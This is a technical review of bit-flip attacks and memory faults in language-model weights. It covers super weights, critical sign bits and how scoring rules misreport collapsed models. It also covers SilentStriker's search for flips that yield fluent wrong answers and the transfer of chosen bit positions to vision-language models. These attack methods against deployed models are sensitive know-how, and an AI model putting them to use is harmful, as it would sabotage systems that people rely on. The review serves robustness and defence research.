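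The super weight of LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533 and that of LLaMA2-13B to coordinate 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already listed both coordinates as sites of massive activations, and the layers match too. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model. Their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, although they state that super weights are always in an early layer.

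Their experiment removed weights rather than flipping bits, but in INT8 a flip can have nearly the same effect. Flipping the sign bit of a weight stored as 127 changes it to −1, which is almost zero. So one flip can break a model either by creating a spike that should not exist or by removing one that the model needs.

Losing the massive activation accounts for only part of the harm. When Yu and colleagues zeroed Llama-7B's super weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose to only about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss, and perplexity was still 721. Even this recovery may be overstated. The scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the undamaged model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the model regained 31% of what it had lost. The super weight also acts on all the other tokens, and losing that effect presumably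 causes part of the damage.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. For five, they used the coordinates found from activation spikes, and for the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Weights chosen by | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
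| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | activation spikes | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | activation spikes | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | activation spikes | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |

All five models in the first group collapsed, and none in the second did. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their results show only that a weight's size alone does not identify a super weight. Guo and colleagues found up to 59 critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was unharmed in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues. Many of those bits are in the down-projection of layer 1, where the super weights of LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-1B are also found.

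Guo and colleagues' count is far higher than six. A likely reason is that all the weights in one column of a matrix multiply the same input. If that input is an outlier, a large change to any of the column's 4,096 weights puts a large error into the main stream. All six super weights of Phi-3-mini lie in just two columns, each in a different layer, which fits this pattern. Guo and colleagues' charts show the layer and type of matrix for each critical bit but not its row and column, so they don't show whether the same happened in Llama-3.1-8B.

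In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the same search to several mixture-of-experts models. All had candidate weights, but zeroing these stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its super weights were in one expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. The share of weights that Wesel gives implies that the model has about 30 billion weights, so it is probably the one that Galil and colleagues ruined with two sign flips in the down-projections of experts in layers 1 and 3.

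Wesel suggests that most such models spread work more evenly because their training penalises uneven use of the experts within each small batch, whereas Qwen3's training balances their use over a much larger batch. He did not test this. The other models still had activation spikes that the search could not trace to any down-projection weight, so they may have single points of failure elsewhere.

### How a feed-forward block makes a spike

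Most matrices receive normalised inputs, which limits how large those inputs can be, but a down-projection's input is not normalised. In LLaMA-style models, the feed-forward block multiplies its normalised input by two matrices, called gate and up. It applies a function called SiLU to the gate result, then multiplies the two results element by element to produce the down-projection's input. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so when both factors are large and positive, doubling the block's input roughly quadruples the product.

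Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that this produces the spikes in LLaMA2-7B. For the affected tokens, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so each output of the block is close to a quadratic function of the block's input. For a few output coordinates, that function grows extremely fast along the same direction, so a token whose vector points that way gets a spike in all of those coordinates at once.

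Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that SiLU behaves this way in only one of six models. They propose a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. For the first token of one random text, that coordinate was 8.8, all the others were below 2 in absolute value, and the output reached magnitudes of about 400.

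To test whether this coordinate was the cause, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest number in each to coordinate 894. This produced spikes, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also proved that, as one input coordinate *x* grows, the output approaches *x*² times a fixed mixture of the down-projection's columns. For coordinate 894, column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared mixing coefficients, so nearly all of the spike passes through one hidden value. Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect from zeroing the largest weights in several models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B, so a model can concentrate this function in very few weights even when zeroing its largest weights has no effect.

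The formula also implies that a critical bit need not be in a down-projection. Reversing the sign of the gate weight between coordinate 894 and hidden value 1417 would turn a large positive input to SiLU into a large negative one. SiLU would reduce that to almost zero, and the spike would disappear. This is a prediction from the formula, and Mao and colleagues do not report it as a result.

The normalisation step before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces those in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where normalisation enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others and the feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

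### What a shared scale adds

These studies explain why some inputs are so large. The other factor is the change in the weight, which in INT8 depends on how many weights share a scale.

Suppose a matrix has one scale for all its weights, set so that the largest becomes 127. Flipping the sign bit of any weight then changes it by slightly more than the size of the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.1, the change is about 0.101. Adding a single outlier of 1.0 raises the change to about 1.008, making it ten times as large for every weight in the matrix, even tiny ones. With an input of 500, the error from one flip rises from about 50 to about 504.

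The outlier also makes storage less precise. A weight of 0.02 would be stored as 25 in the first case and as 3 in the second. Yu and colleagues studied super weights partly because such outliers make compressed models less accurate.

Many systems use a separate scale for each row of a matrix (the weights that feed one output), so an outlier enlarges only the flips in its own row. A super weight's row is still exposed to these larger flips, and that row produces the coordinate where the massive activation appears. Sharing each scale among fewer weights limits the effect further. This may be one reason why Das and colleagues needed more flips for 4-bit models, whose scales each cover a small block of weights, but none of these studies varied only the grouping.

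Floating-point weights have no shared scale, but under Guo and colleagues' range rule an outlier has a similar effect by widening the permitted range. An early down-projection with a super weight has both an enormous input and a wide permitted range, which would explain why so many of Llama-3.1-8B's critical bits are there.

### Three failures traced to one bit

Liu and Chen flipped bits in OPT-125M's INT8 weights at random, with a 0.03% probability for each bit in each of 500 runs. Perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 of the runs and reached 6,442 in the worst. For some of the failed runs, they narrowed down the flipped bits until they found single bits that caused a collapse alone. They call such a bit a single point of failure and analyse one in each of three models.

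| Model | Matrix | Largest value of the input | Rank among the matrix's inputs | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | first feed-forward matrix, layer 2 | 7.8 | 2 of 768 | 25.2 → 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | value matrix of attention, layer 1 | 9.4 | 1 of 4,096 | 5.2 → 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gate matrix, layer 1 | 141 | 1 of 3,584 | 6.1 → 428,000 |

All three critical bits are sign bits of weights in early layers, and each weight multiplies one of the two largest inputs to its matrix. If input size were unrelated to the failures, the chance of all three inputs ranking that high would be less than one in a billion. But Liu and Chen chose which cases to analyse, and three cases are too few to tell how many critical bits lack a large input.

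None of the three weights is in a down-projection, and at least two are not on the path of a massive activation. In Llama-2-7B, the weight takes its input from coordinate 1512, not 1415 or 2533, and comes just before the feed-forward block that creates the spikes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip is two layers before the first layer in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw spikes form. Smaller outliers can evidently be enough, perhaps because the error reaches the amplifying layer and grows there.

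The input of 141 in Qwen2.5-7B is larger than normalisation alone can produce, because normalised values cannot exceed 60, the square root of 3,584. The learned weight that follows normalisation must therefore have multiplied this coordinate by at least 2.3.

Liu and Chen's defence gives some causal support for this explanation. It mixes large inputs with others so that no single weight is multiplied by the whole outlier. The defence worked far better when it thoroughly mixed the most sensitive inputs than when it did the same to randomly chosen ones.

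### Normalisation weights and Gemma's middle layers

Liu and Chen left normalisation weights out of their analysis, but Guo and colleagues found critical bits among the values that stay in 16-bit format, which include these weights. The formula *dx* applies to them differently because a normalisation weight multiplies one coordinate, which every output of the next matrices then uses. In a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights, an error in one normalisation weight before a feed-forward block changes 28,672 sums, so it can do harm without an extreme input.

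Sun, Chen and colleagues, who studied undamaged models, cite earlier work in which zeroing outlier normalisation weights ruined GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-13B, the weight belonged to coordinate 2100, which also carries a massive activation. This makes it plausible that some normalisation weights are critical, but none of these studies traced the effect of flipping a bit in one.

Gemma3-12B fits this explanation less well. Its critical bits cluster in layers 11 to 17, whereas the massive activations in the LLaMA and Qwen models begin within roughly the first seven layers. Unlike those models, Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each block before adding it to the main stream. That would cap the error from a flipped down-projection weight but leave the normalisation weights exposed. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' results: they could not break the model with any single INT8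 flip, but succeeded once they included 16-bit values. It does not explain why the middle layers are the vulnerable ones. Gemma's own massive activations may form there, which measuring its activations layer by layer could show.

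## What collapse looks like, and how it is scored

Many of the attacks described so far reduce a model's MMLU accuracy to 0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because a badly damaged model usually doesn't name any of the four answer letters. Depending on the scoring rule, such a model can score either 0% or about 25%.

### Three ways to score the same test

Hugging Face's blog post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for scoring MMLU. The original program compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, requires the model to write the correct letter itself. An early version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness compares the probabilities of the four full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

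Suppose a damaged model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a newline, 0.0004 to A, and less to each of the other letters. It will write a newline, which HELM marks as wrong. The original program ignores the newline and records the answer A. If A is the most probable letter on every question, the model gets a point whenever A is correct, which is about a quarter of the time.

| What the model does on every question | Score if it must write the letter | Score if only the four letters compete |
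| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a newline and always ranks A above B, C and D | 0% | about 25% |
| Writes A | about 25% | about 25% |
| Writes a newline but ranks the correct letter above the other three | 0% | 100% |

The last row is an extreme case, but it shows that a score of 0% does not prove that the model has lost its knowledge. Hugging Face illustrates the same effect with a model whose most likely next token is "Zygote". This model gets the point under the original rule if the correct letter ranks first among the four, but it gets no point under HELM's rule.

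For undamaged models, these two rules give similar scores. On the eight models Hugging Face tested, the scores differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, and LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% under one rule and 63.7% under the other. The gap widens when a model stops answering in letters, which a bit flip can cause. Teams often choose a rule for practical reasons. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM dropped token probabilities because many commercial models do not reveal them.

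Guo and colleagues, whose attack needs one flip, count only exact matches with the reference answer. A model that guessed on their 100 questions would have about a three in ten trillion chance of getting every one wrong, so their scores of zero must come from models that no longer give valid answers. Das and colleagues do not explain how they extract answers, but the zeros they reported probably have the same cause.

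The scoring rule also affects which bits count as critical. Under exact matching, a model that writes nonsense always scores below the 25% threshold. If the scorer instead took whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, the same model would fall below the threshold only by chance.

This may also explain why, in their transfer tests, flips chosen using MMLU reduced scores to 0% on two other tasks but only to 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy. They ran ARC-Easy through EleutherAI's harness, which normally scores that test by comparing the probabilities of the offered answers. If they kept that setting, a score of zero was practically impossible. A model that knows nothing may also score above 25%, since features such as an answer's length affect its probability. In Hugging Face's comparison, the three weakest models scored 25% to 27% when only the probabilities of the answer letters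 were compared, and 33% to 35% when those of the full answers were. Those models were undamaged and may have known some of the answers, but their scores suggest that 32% is weak evidence that any ability survived the flips.

The text classifiers that Galil and colleagues attacked can only output one of two labels, so invalid answers cannot explain the models' below-chance scores.

### Crashes, loops and nonsense

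A flip can also crash the program, as happened when Guo and colleagues ran the older gradient search on Qwen-1.8B. The last recorded accuracy was 73%, but this is not evidence of robustness, because a model that cannot finish a calculation is unusable.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, seem to have handled crashes in the opposite way. They flipped bits in GGUF files, which pack a whole compressed model into one file. For flips in the file's header, they report accuracy of 0 and perplexity of exactly 100, which look like placeholders for a file that no longer loads. They also report single flips that made models produce harmful text. That claim needs caution because the average accuracy in that group had fallen to 5.2%, a panel of AI agents judged the output, and they mention units of 500 flips when describing the experiment.

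Models that keep running fail in several ways. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered competition mathematics problems by repeating one sentence, a promise to help with the solution. After four flips chosen by the other version of the method, it kept writing "I am a student". As Galil and colleagues point out, neither output was close to a correct solution. Both sentences are still correct English, whereas the GenBFA outputs printed in *SilentStriker* are strings of programming names, punctuation and word fragments. Some attacks, including Groundhog and *BitHydra* (2025), aim for endless output rather than wrong answers, and *BitHydra* measures success by output length.

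### Testing 64 bits from each of five selectors

Wang and colleagues systematically tested how flipping a single bit changes a model's answers. The older selectors choose bits to flip together, so their developers had mostly not tested each bit alone. Wang and colleagues took the top 64 bits from each of five selectors on three models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B) and tested each bit separately, for a total of 960 tests.

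Two of the selectors, DNL and 1P-DNL, use no real text. The other three, GDF-BFA, AttentionBreaker and Progressive Bit Search, each received 16 Wikipedia passages. For each test, the team restored the original weights, converted the matrix containing the chosen bit to INT8, flipped the bit, and converted the matrix back to BF16. The baseline went through the same conversion without the flip, so rounding errors cannot account for the differences.

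They gave each matrix a single scale, which makes flips more damaging in any matrix that contains an outlier. They measured perplexity on 128 other Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. A score near 25% then has a random error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with more than four on the 100 questions Guo and colleagues used.

The table shows how many of each selector's 64 bits raised perplexity to at least 1,000, and how many cut the model's MMLU accuracy by at least half.

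| Selector | Llama-2: perplexity | Llama-2: accuracy halved | Gemma-2: perplexity | Gemma-2: accuracy halved | Mistral: perplexity | Mistral: accuracy halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| GDF-BFA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |
| Progressive Bit Search | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 44 |

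AttentionBreaker's candidates were by far the most harmful on Llama-2 and Mistral, where most of them did severe damage alone.

On Gemma-2, none of AttentionBreaker's bits reduced accuracy by as much as a tenth, while Progressive Bit Search found three that at least halved it. A model that withstands one selector may therefore still be vulnerable to another. The counts also don't measure how many harmful bits each model has, because a selector can take many of its candidates from one matrix and find 60 harmful bits or none depending on which matrix it chooses. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2 has weaker activation outliers, but they did not measure them.

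### When a drop of 0.47 is total failure

The AttentionBreaker row for Llama-2 seems contradictory, because 61 bits wrecked the model's predictions but only one halved its accuracy. The explanation lies in how the study measures lost accuracy. Its relative accuracy drop is

RAD = 1 − (accuracy with the flip)/(accuracy without it),

and the results fall into three groups, below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.5 or more. Llama-2 scores only 47.1% before any flip. If it falls to 25%, it has lost everything that separates it from a guesser, but its relative drop is 1 − 25/47.1 = 0.47, which belongs to the middle group.

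| Model | Accuracy without a flip | Relative drop at 25% accuracy | Accuracy at a relative drop of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 0.47 | 23.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 0.54 | 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 0.61 | 32.1% |

This reading is correct only if the study compared just the four answer letters when scoring MMLU. The paper does not state its scoring rule, but its other results show that it must have done this. Wang and colleagues also recorded which token each damaged model ranked first in its entire vocabulary. For 60 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits on Llama-2, that token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. If these models had needed to write the letter, they could have answered at most 10% of the questions correctly, and the relative drop would have been at least 0.79. Yet 63 of the 64 bits are in the middle group.

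The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference for these bits. Under exact matching, Llama-2 would score 10% or less after each of the 60 flips. Under the study's rule, it scored between 23.6% and 42.4%, the limits of the middle group, after all but one of them. The groups do not show where in that range each score lies, but a model with a perplexity above 1,000 that hardly ever ranks a letter first probably scores near 25%.

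The measure also distorts comparisons between models. Mistral, with 62 bits in the top group, looks far more fragile than Llama-2, with one. But Mistral enters the top group at 32.1%, well above chance, while Llama-2 has to fall slightly below chance to get there. By perplexity, the order is reversed, with 61 severe bits for Llama-2 and 48 for Mistral. A fairer measure would be the share of above-chance accuracy lost,

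(accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − 25%),

which is 1 for any model that falls to the level of guessing. A fall from 47.1% to 36% would then count as a loss of about half, instead of a relative drop of 0.24.

Perplexity alone would also be misleading. Progressive Bit Search found 44 bits that halved Mistral's accuracy, but only six of them raised perplexity to 1,000 or more.

### The same answer to every question

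Wang and colleagues also measured whether a damaged model gives the same output to different inputs. Their metric, output string dominance, is the share of inputs that produce the most common output. If a model answers 700 of the 1,140 MMLU questions with a newline, its dominance is about 0.61. For MMLU, they compare only the first token of each answer, so the metric would not detect a model that begins each answer differently and then repeats itself.

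On Llama-2, 53 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits pushed dominance above 0.5, and the dominant output was most often a newline or other blank space. With 61 of Progressive Bit Search's bits, the model still ranked a letter first on every question. However, 18 bits made one output dominate, and in 16 of those cases that output was the letter A. With at least 14 of the 18, the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.

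That last result is less alarming than it looks. The paper does not report dominance for the undamaged models. If Llama-2 already answered A on nearly half of the questions, a slight shift would push its dominance past 0.5.

The measure could still help the owner of a deployed model, because they can detect repeated outputs without knowing the correct answers. But it would miss many failures. On Mistral, at least 31 of the bits chosen by Progressive Bit Search halved accuracy without making any single output dominate.

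### The same positions in vision-language models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination further. An attacker could therefore search a public language model for bits to flip, then flip the bits at the same positions in a vision-language model built from it, even if that model's weights are not public. Wang and colleagues tested this on nine vision-language models, three built from each of three language models. They matched positions by matrix name and the weight's place in the matrix, without searching again. The test consisted of 300 open-ended questions about images.

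The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, with a relative accuracy drop of at least 0.5. A range shows the lowest and highest counts among the three vision-language models.

| Selector | Llama-2 | Vision-language models with Llama-2 | Mistral | Vision-language models with Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 0 | 9 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF-BFA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
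| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive Bit Search | 0 | 2 | 44 | 33–46 |

The harmful positions clearly carry over, even though further training can change the weights. But the jump from one bit to 64 does not show that adding vision made Llama-2 more fragile. The flips had probably ruined the language model just as thoroughly, although its MMLU score stayed near 25% because the scoring compares four answer letters. The image questions are open-ended, so a model that writes newlines scores close to zero.

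In the models built on Gemma-2, only Progressive Bit Search found bits that halved accuracy, five or six per model. The paper's introduction reports drops of at least 50% in the evaluated configurations but doesn't mention that many of the selected bits had almost no effect. None of DNL's 64 bits lowered accuracy by even a tenth in the models built on Llama-2 or Gemma-2.

### SilentStriker: wrong answers in readable English

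All of these failures are easy to notice. *SilentStriker*, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, aims instead to make a model give wrong answers in natural language. The obvious approach, raising the loss, also raises perplexity and makes the output less natural.

The team, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, replaced the usual loss with one that penalises particular words. They ran the undamaged model on a couple of simple questions written by GPT-4o and collected its answers. From these they removed function words such as pronouns, prepositions and articles, along with adverbs and punctuation. For a question about the tallest mountain, the remaining key words included "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas". If *K* is the set of key tokens and *pᵢ*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* at position *i* of the answer, the attack looks for flips that minimise

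*L* = (Σᵢ Σ *pᵢ*(*t*))² + perplexity,

where the inner sum runs over the tokens in *K*. Suppose the key tokens' probabilities add up to 12 over an answer with a perplexity of 5. The total is 144 + 5 = 149. If some flips reduce the sum to 2 and raise perplexity to 20, the total falls to 24, so the search accepts them. Flips that produce gibberish might reduce the sum to zero but raise perplexity to 100,000, so the search rejects them.

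The paper does not specify whether the second term measures the perplexity of the original answer or of the damaged model's new answer. If the term measured the original answer's perplexity, the two terms would conflict, because that answer contains the words that the first term suppresses.

The search is a variant of Progressive Bit Search that flips ten bits per round, all in the attention or feed-forward matrix where they reduce *L* the most. The main experiments used 50 flips for INT8 models and 100 for models in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In the INT8 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy collapsed at about 20 flips and then changed little. In the FP4 version, it collapsed at about 40 flips when the team flipped the bit in each weight that changed its value the most, but flipping the top bit every time had no noticeable effect even after 500 flips.

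The table shows the INT8 results on GSM8K word problems, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. GPT-4o scored naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Naturalness on GSM8K | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
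| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

Accuracy also fell to between 4% and 13% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. GSM8K and TriviaQA have no answer options, so guessing would score almost 0% and these scores are not below chance. GenBFA, run with the same number of flips, reduced accuracy to 0% in every model, with a naturalness of 0 and perplexities above 300,000.

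Both parts of the objective are necessary. When the team removed the perplexity term, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell to zero, but naturalness also fell, to 8.5. When they kept only the perplexity term, which favors flips that make text more predictable, fifty flips left accuracy at 63.1% and improved perplexity to 14.1, from 19.5 in the undamaged model.

The claim that naturalness falls only slightly holds for LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but not for the other four models, which lost 17 to 30 points on the same test. (The correct score for LLaMA-3.1-8B is 63.0. The paper's introduction gives 61.1, which is the score for a different attack in the results table.) The judge was also extremely lenient. Its instructions were to ignore errors of fact and logic, and they suggested 60 points for "Superposition compute bit quantum use." After the INT8 attacks, naturalness on the three tests ranged from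 52 to 76, so text of that quality would score within the range.

The printed examples vary in plausibility. Asked for the first president of the United States, the damaged model gives Thomas Jefferson, a fluent and plausible mistake. Its answer for the tallest mountain, Mauna Kea, is defensible if one measures from the sea floor. But it also describes a CPU as a device for listening to music, and its response to a translation request is that it is 73 years old. A filter for gibberish would miss output like this, but a reader who knows roughly what the answer should be would notice the errors. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. *TFL* (2026), which describes an attack that does control specific outputs, classifies SilentStriker as untargeted.

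This partial disguise takes more bit flips. Guo and colleagues broke the same model, in the same format, with one flip, while SilentStriker needed about 20. SilentStriker adds flips in groups of ten, so its exact minimum is unknown.

### What a sound test should report

A study of bit flips should state its scoring rule. For multiple-choice tests, it should report two accuracies, one for the answers the model writes and one for its ranking of the offered letters. If written accuracy is 0% but ranking accuracy is 70%, the model has lost the answer format but kept much of its knowledge. If ranking accuracy is also down to 25%, which is chance level with four options, the model has lost both. The study should also report the share of invalid answers and count crashes separately.

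People need to check automatic scores even for undamaged models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read 1,000 responses from eight language models and mark either the intended letter or "no valid answer". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. Scoring by comparing letter probabilities had a kappa of 94.1 with the annotators when the prompt demanded a fixed format, but only 74.7 when the models could write freely. Damaged models often ignore the format, so publishing a sample of their raw output would let readers judge the scores.

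The measured damage also depends on the task. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected random faults into running models and found that some still gave correct results about 60% of the time on GSM8K after eight faults, while GPT-2's rate on Wikipedia text fell from 68.6% to below 10%. At least one task should be open-ended, so that a model cannot score by guessing from a list of options. Perplexity is useful alongside task accuracy but is a poor substitute for it. GDF-BFA's search stops at a perplexity of 100. By that standard, SilentStriker's attack on LLaMA-3.1-8B would not count as a success, because perplexity was only 60, even though accuracy was down to 7.6%.

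A targeted attack should be compared with random flips in the same matrices and bit positions. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), random hardware faults while a model was running lowered accuracy by at most about 5%. Those faults were often temporary, whereas a flipped weight stays flipped, so this result cannot replace a control with the same model, number format and number of flips as the attack.

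## Does greater size protect a model?

Greater size can make a random bit flip less likely to harm a model, but it doesn't necessarily limit the harm that the worst flip can do. If *K* of a model's *N* stored bits are critical, a random flip hits one of them with probability *K*/*N*, which redundancy can make very small. But an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs the model to have only one critical bit (or a few, since not every memory cell can flip), no matter how many harmless bits it has.

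Greater size could make a model less vulnerable to random bit flips but more vulnerable to deliberate ones. Suppose an activation outlier feeds one column of a down-projection matrix, and every weight in that column has a critical bit. Doubling the model's width makes the column twice as long and the matrix four times as large. A random flip in the matrix is then half as likely to hit a critical bit, but an attacker has twice as many critical bits to choose from.

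The effect of size on random flips also depends on whether every model gets the same number of flips or the same error rate. If *K* of a model's *N* bits are critical, *n* random flips will hit *nK*/*N* critical bits on average, which favours large models if *K* stays the same. But natural memory errors occur at some rate *r* per bit, so a model that takes up more memory also has more of them. Then *n* = *rN*, and the expected number of critical hits is *rK*, which does not depend on *N*.

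### Critical bits in four sizes of Qwen3

Four of the seven models that Guo and colleagues attacked with SBFA are Qwen3 models of different sizes, so we can compare sizes within one family. The table gives the number of critical bits in the BF16 versions. The last column is the MMLU count divided by the number of stored bits.

| Model | Stored bits | Critical bits, MMLU | Critical bits, SST-2 | Chance that a random flip hits a known MMLU one |
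| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 billion | 53 | 62 | 1.9 × 10^−9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 billion | 15 | 15 | 2.3 × 10^−10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 130 billion | 38 | 30 | 2.9 × 10^−10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 237 billion | 40 | 37 | 1.7 × 10^−10 |

The number of critical bits does not rise or fall steadily with model size. The smallest model has the most and the second smallest has the fewest. When the search could change only INT8 weights, it found two critical bits on MMLU in each of the four sizes. Guo and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not determine vulnerability. Their three models with 7 to 8 billion weights are better evidence for this. In BF16, Qwen2.5-7B has 8 critical bits, Qwen3-8B has 38 and LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct has 52, a spread as wide as the one across the whole Qwen3 family.

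The chance in the last column falls by a factor of about 11 from the smallest model to the largest. But no count could exceed the search's limit of 100 candidates, so Qwen3-14B was bound to look safer than Qwen3-1.7B by this measure. Even if every candidate in Qwen3-14B had been critical, its figure would have been 4.2 × 10^−10, less than a quarter of the figure for Qwen3-1.7B.

All of these counts are lower bounds. A hundred candidates amount to one weight in 17 million for the smallest model and one in 148 million for the largest. The range rule also excludes most flips of the top exponent bit, which do the greatest damage in BF16. Nearly every weight has such a bit to flip, so these bits make up about one-sixteenth of the model's bits. If most of these flips ruin the model, the true chance that a random flip ruins a BF16 model is closer to 6% than to one in a billion. That chance would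 also be about the same at every size, because it depends on the number format.

### 200,000 random flips or a single chosen one

INT8 weights have no exponent bits, so random flips in them show the effect of redundancy more clearly. In Liu and Chen's scan of OPT-125M, the matrices exposed to flips contain about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits. At an error rate of 3 × 10^−4 per bit, each run therefore flipped about 204,000 bits, yet perplexity passed 100 in only 26 of the 500 runs. By contrast, the single point of failure they isolated in this model can ruin it alone.

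Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials at the same error rate on each of four larger models.

| Model | Flips per run | Runs with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity | Critical bits implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | about 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 | about 180 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | about 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | about 3 |
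| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 | about 115 |

The last column is a rough estimate, not a result from the paper. If a run fails whenever it hits at least one of *K* critical bits, the failure rate is

1 − e^(−*rK*),

and with *r* = 3 × 10^−4, a failure rate of 5.2% implies that *K* is about 180. This assumes that one bit causes each failure, which Liu and Chen confirmed only for some of the runs. Some bits may be fatal only in combination with the other flips. The estimates based on one or two failures are also very uncertain, since one failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with up to about 19 critical bits.

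Even so, the method has an advantage over SBFA because it doesn't use a ranking to choose which bits to test. For Qwen2.5-7B in INT8, SBFA's search found two critical bits on MMLU, compared with the 115 or so implied here. The two studies define failure differently, but a gap this large suggests that a list of 100 candidates can miss most of a model's critical bits.

The smallest model failed most often, but one of the two largest came second, failing far more often than models with one-fourteenth and one-seventh as many weights. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are nearly the same size, and both received about 15 million flips per run in the same number format. One failed once and the other 34 times, so something other than size must account for the difference.

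Size made little difference when the attacker chose which bits to flip. Liu and Chen ran Progressive Bit Search on eight undefended models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and each model's perplexity rose above 100 within 2 to 18 flips. One of the eight was Llama-2-7B, which survived 15.5 million random flips in 999 of 1,000 runs.

### Random faults across a 21-fold range of sizes

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of model sizes under random faults. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on four multiple-choice tests. In each run, they flipped two bits of a random weight in a random layer, then restored them afterwards. They flipped two bits because the error-correcting memory in data-centre graphics cards normally repairs a single one. Each test had 100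 questions, and they ran each question 1,000 times.

A direct comparison of models of different sizes showed no clear relationship between size and resilience. An earlier passage in the same paper states that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults, but the comparison does not support this. The comparison is better evidence because the models came from one family and faced the same tests and number of bit flips.

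The number format probably explains why size made so little difference. In a separate experiment with GSM8K word problems, memory faults led to repeated or meaningless text in 13.28% of outputs, apparently in Qwen2.5-7B. Two bits chosen at random from a 16-bit weight have a 2/16, or 12.5%, chance of including the top exponent bit. The close match suggests that flipping this bit in almost any weight ruins the output, and Sun and colleagues traced most of the distorted outputs to the top two bits. A model with 32 billion weights has the same proportion of top exponent bits as one with 1.5 billion.

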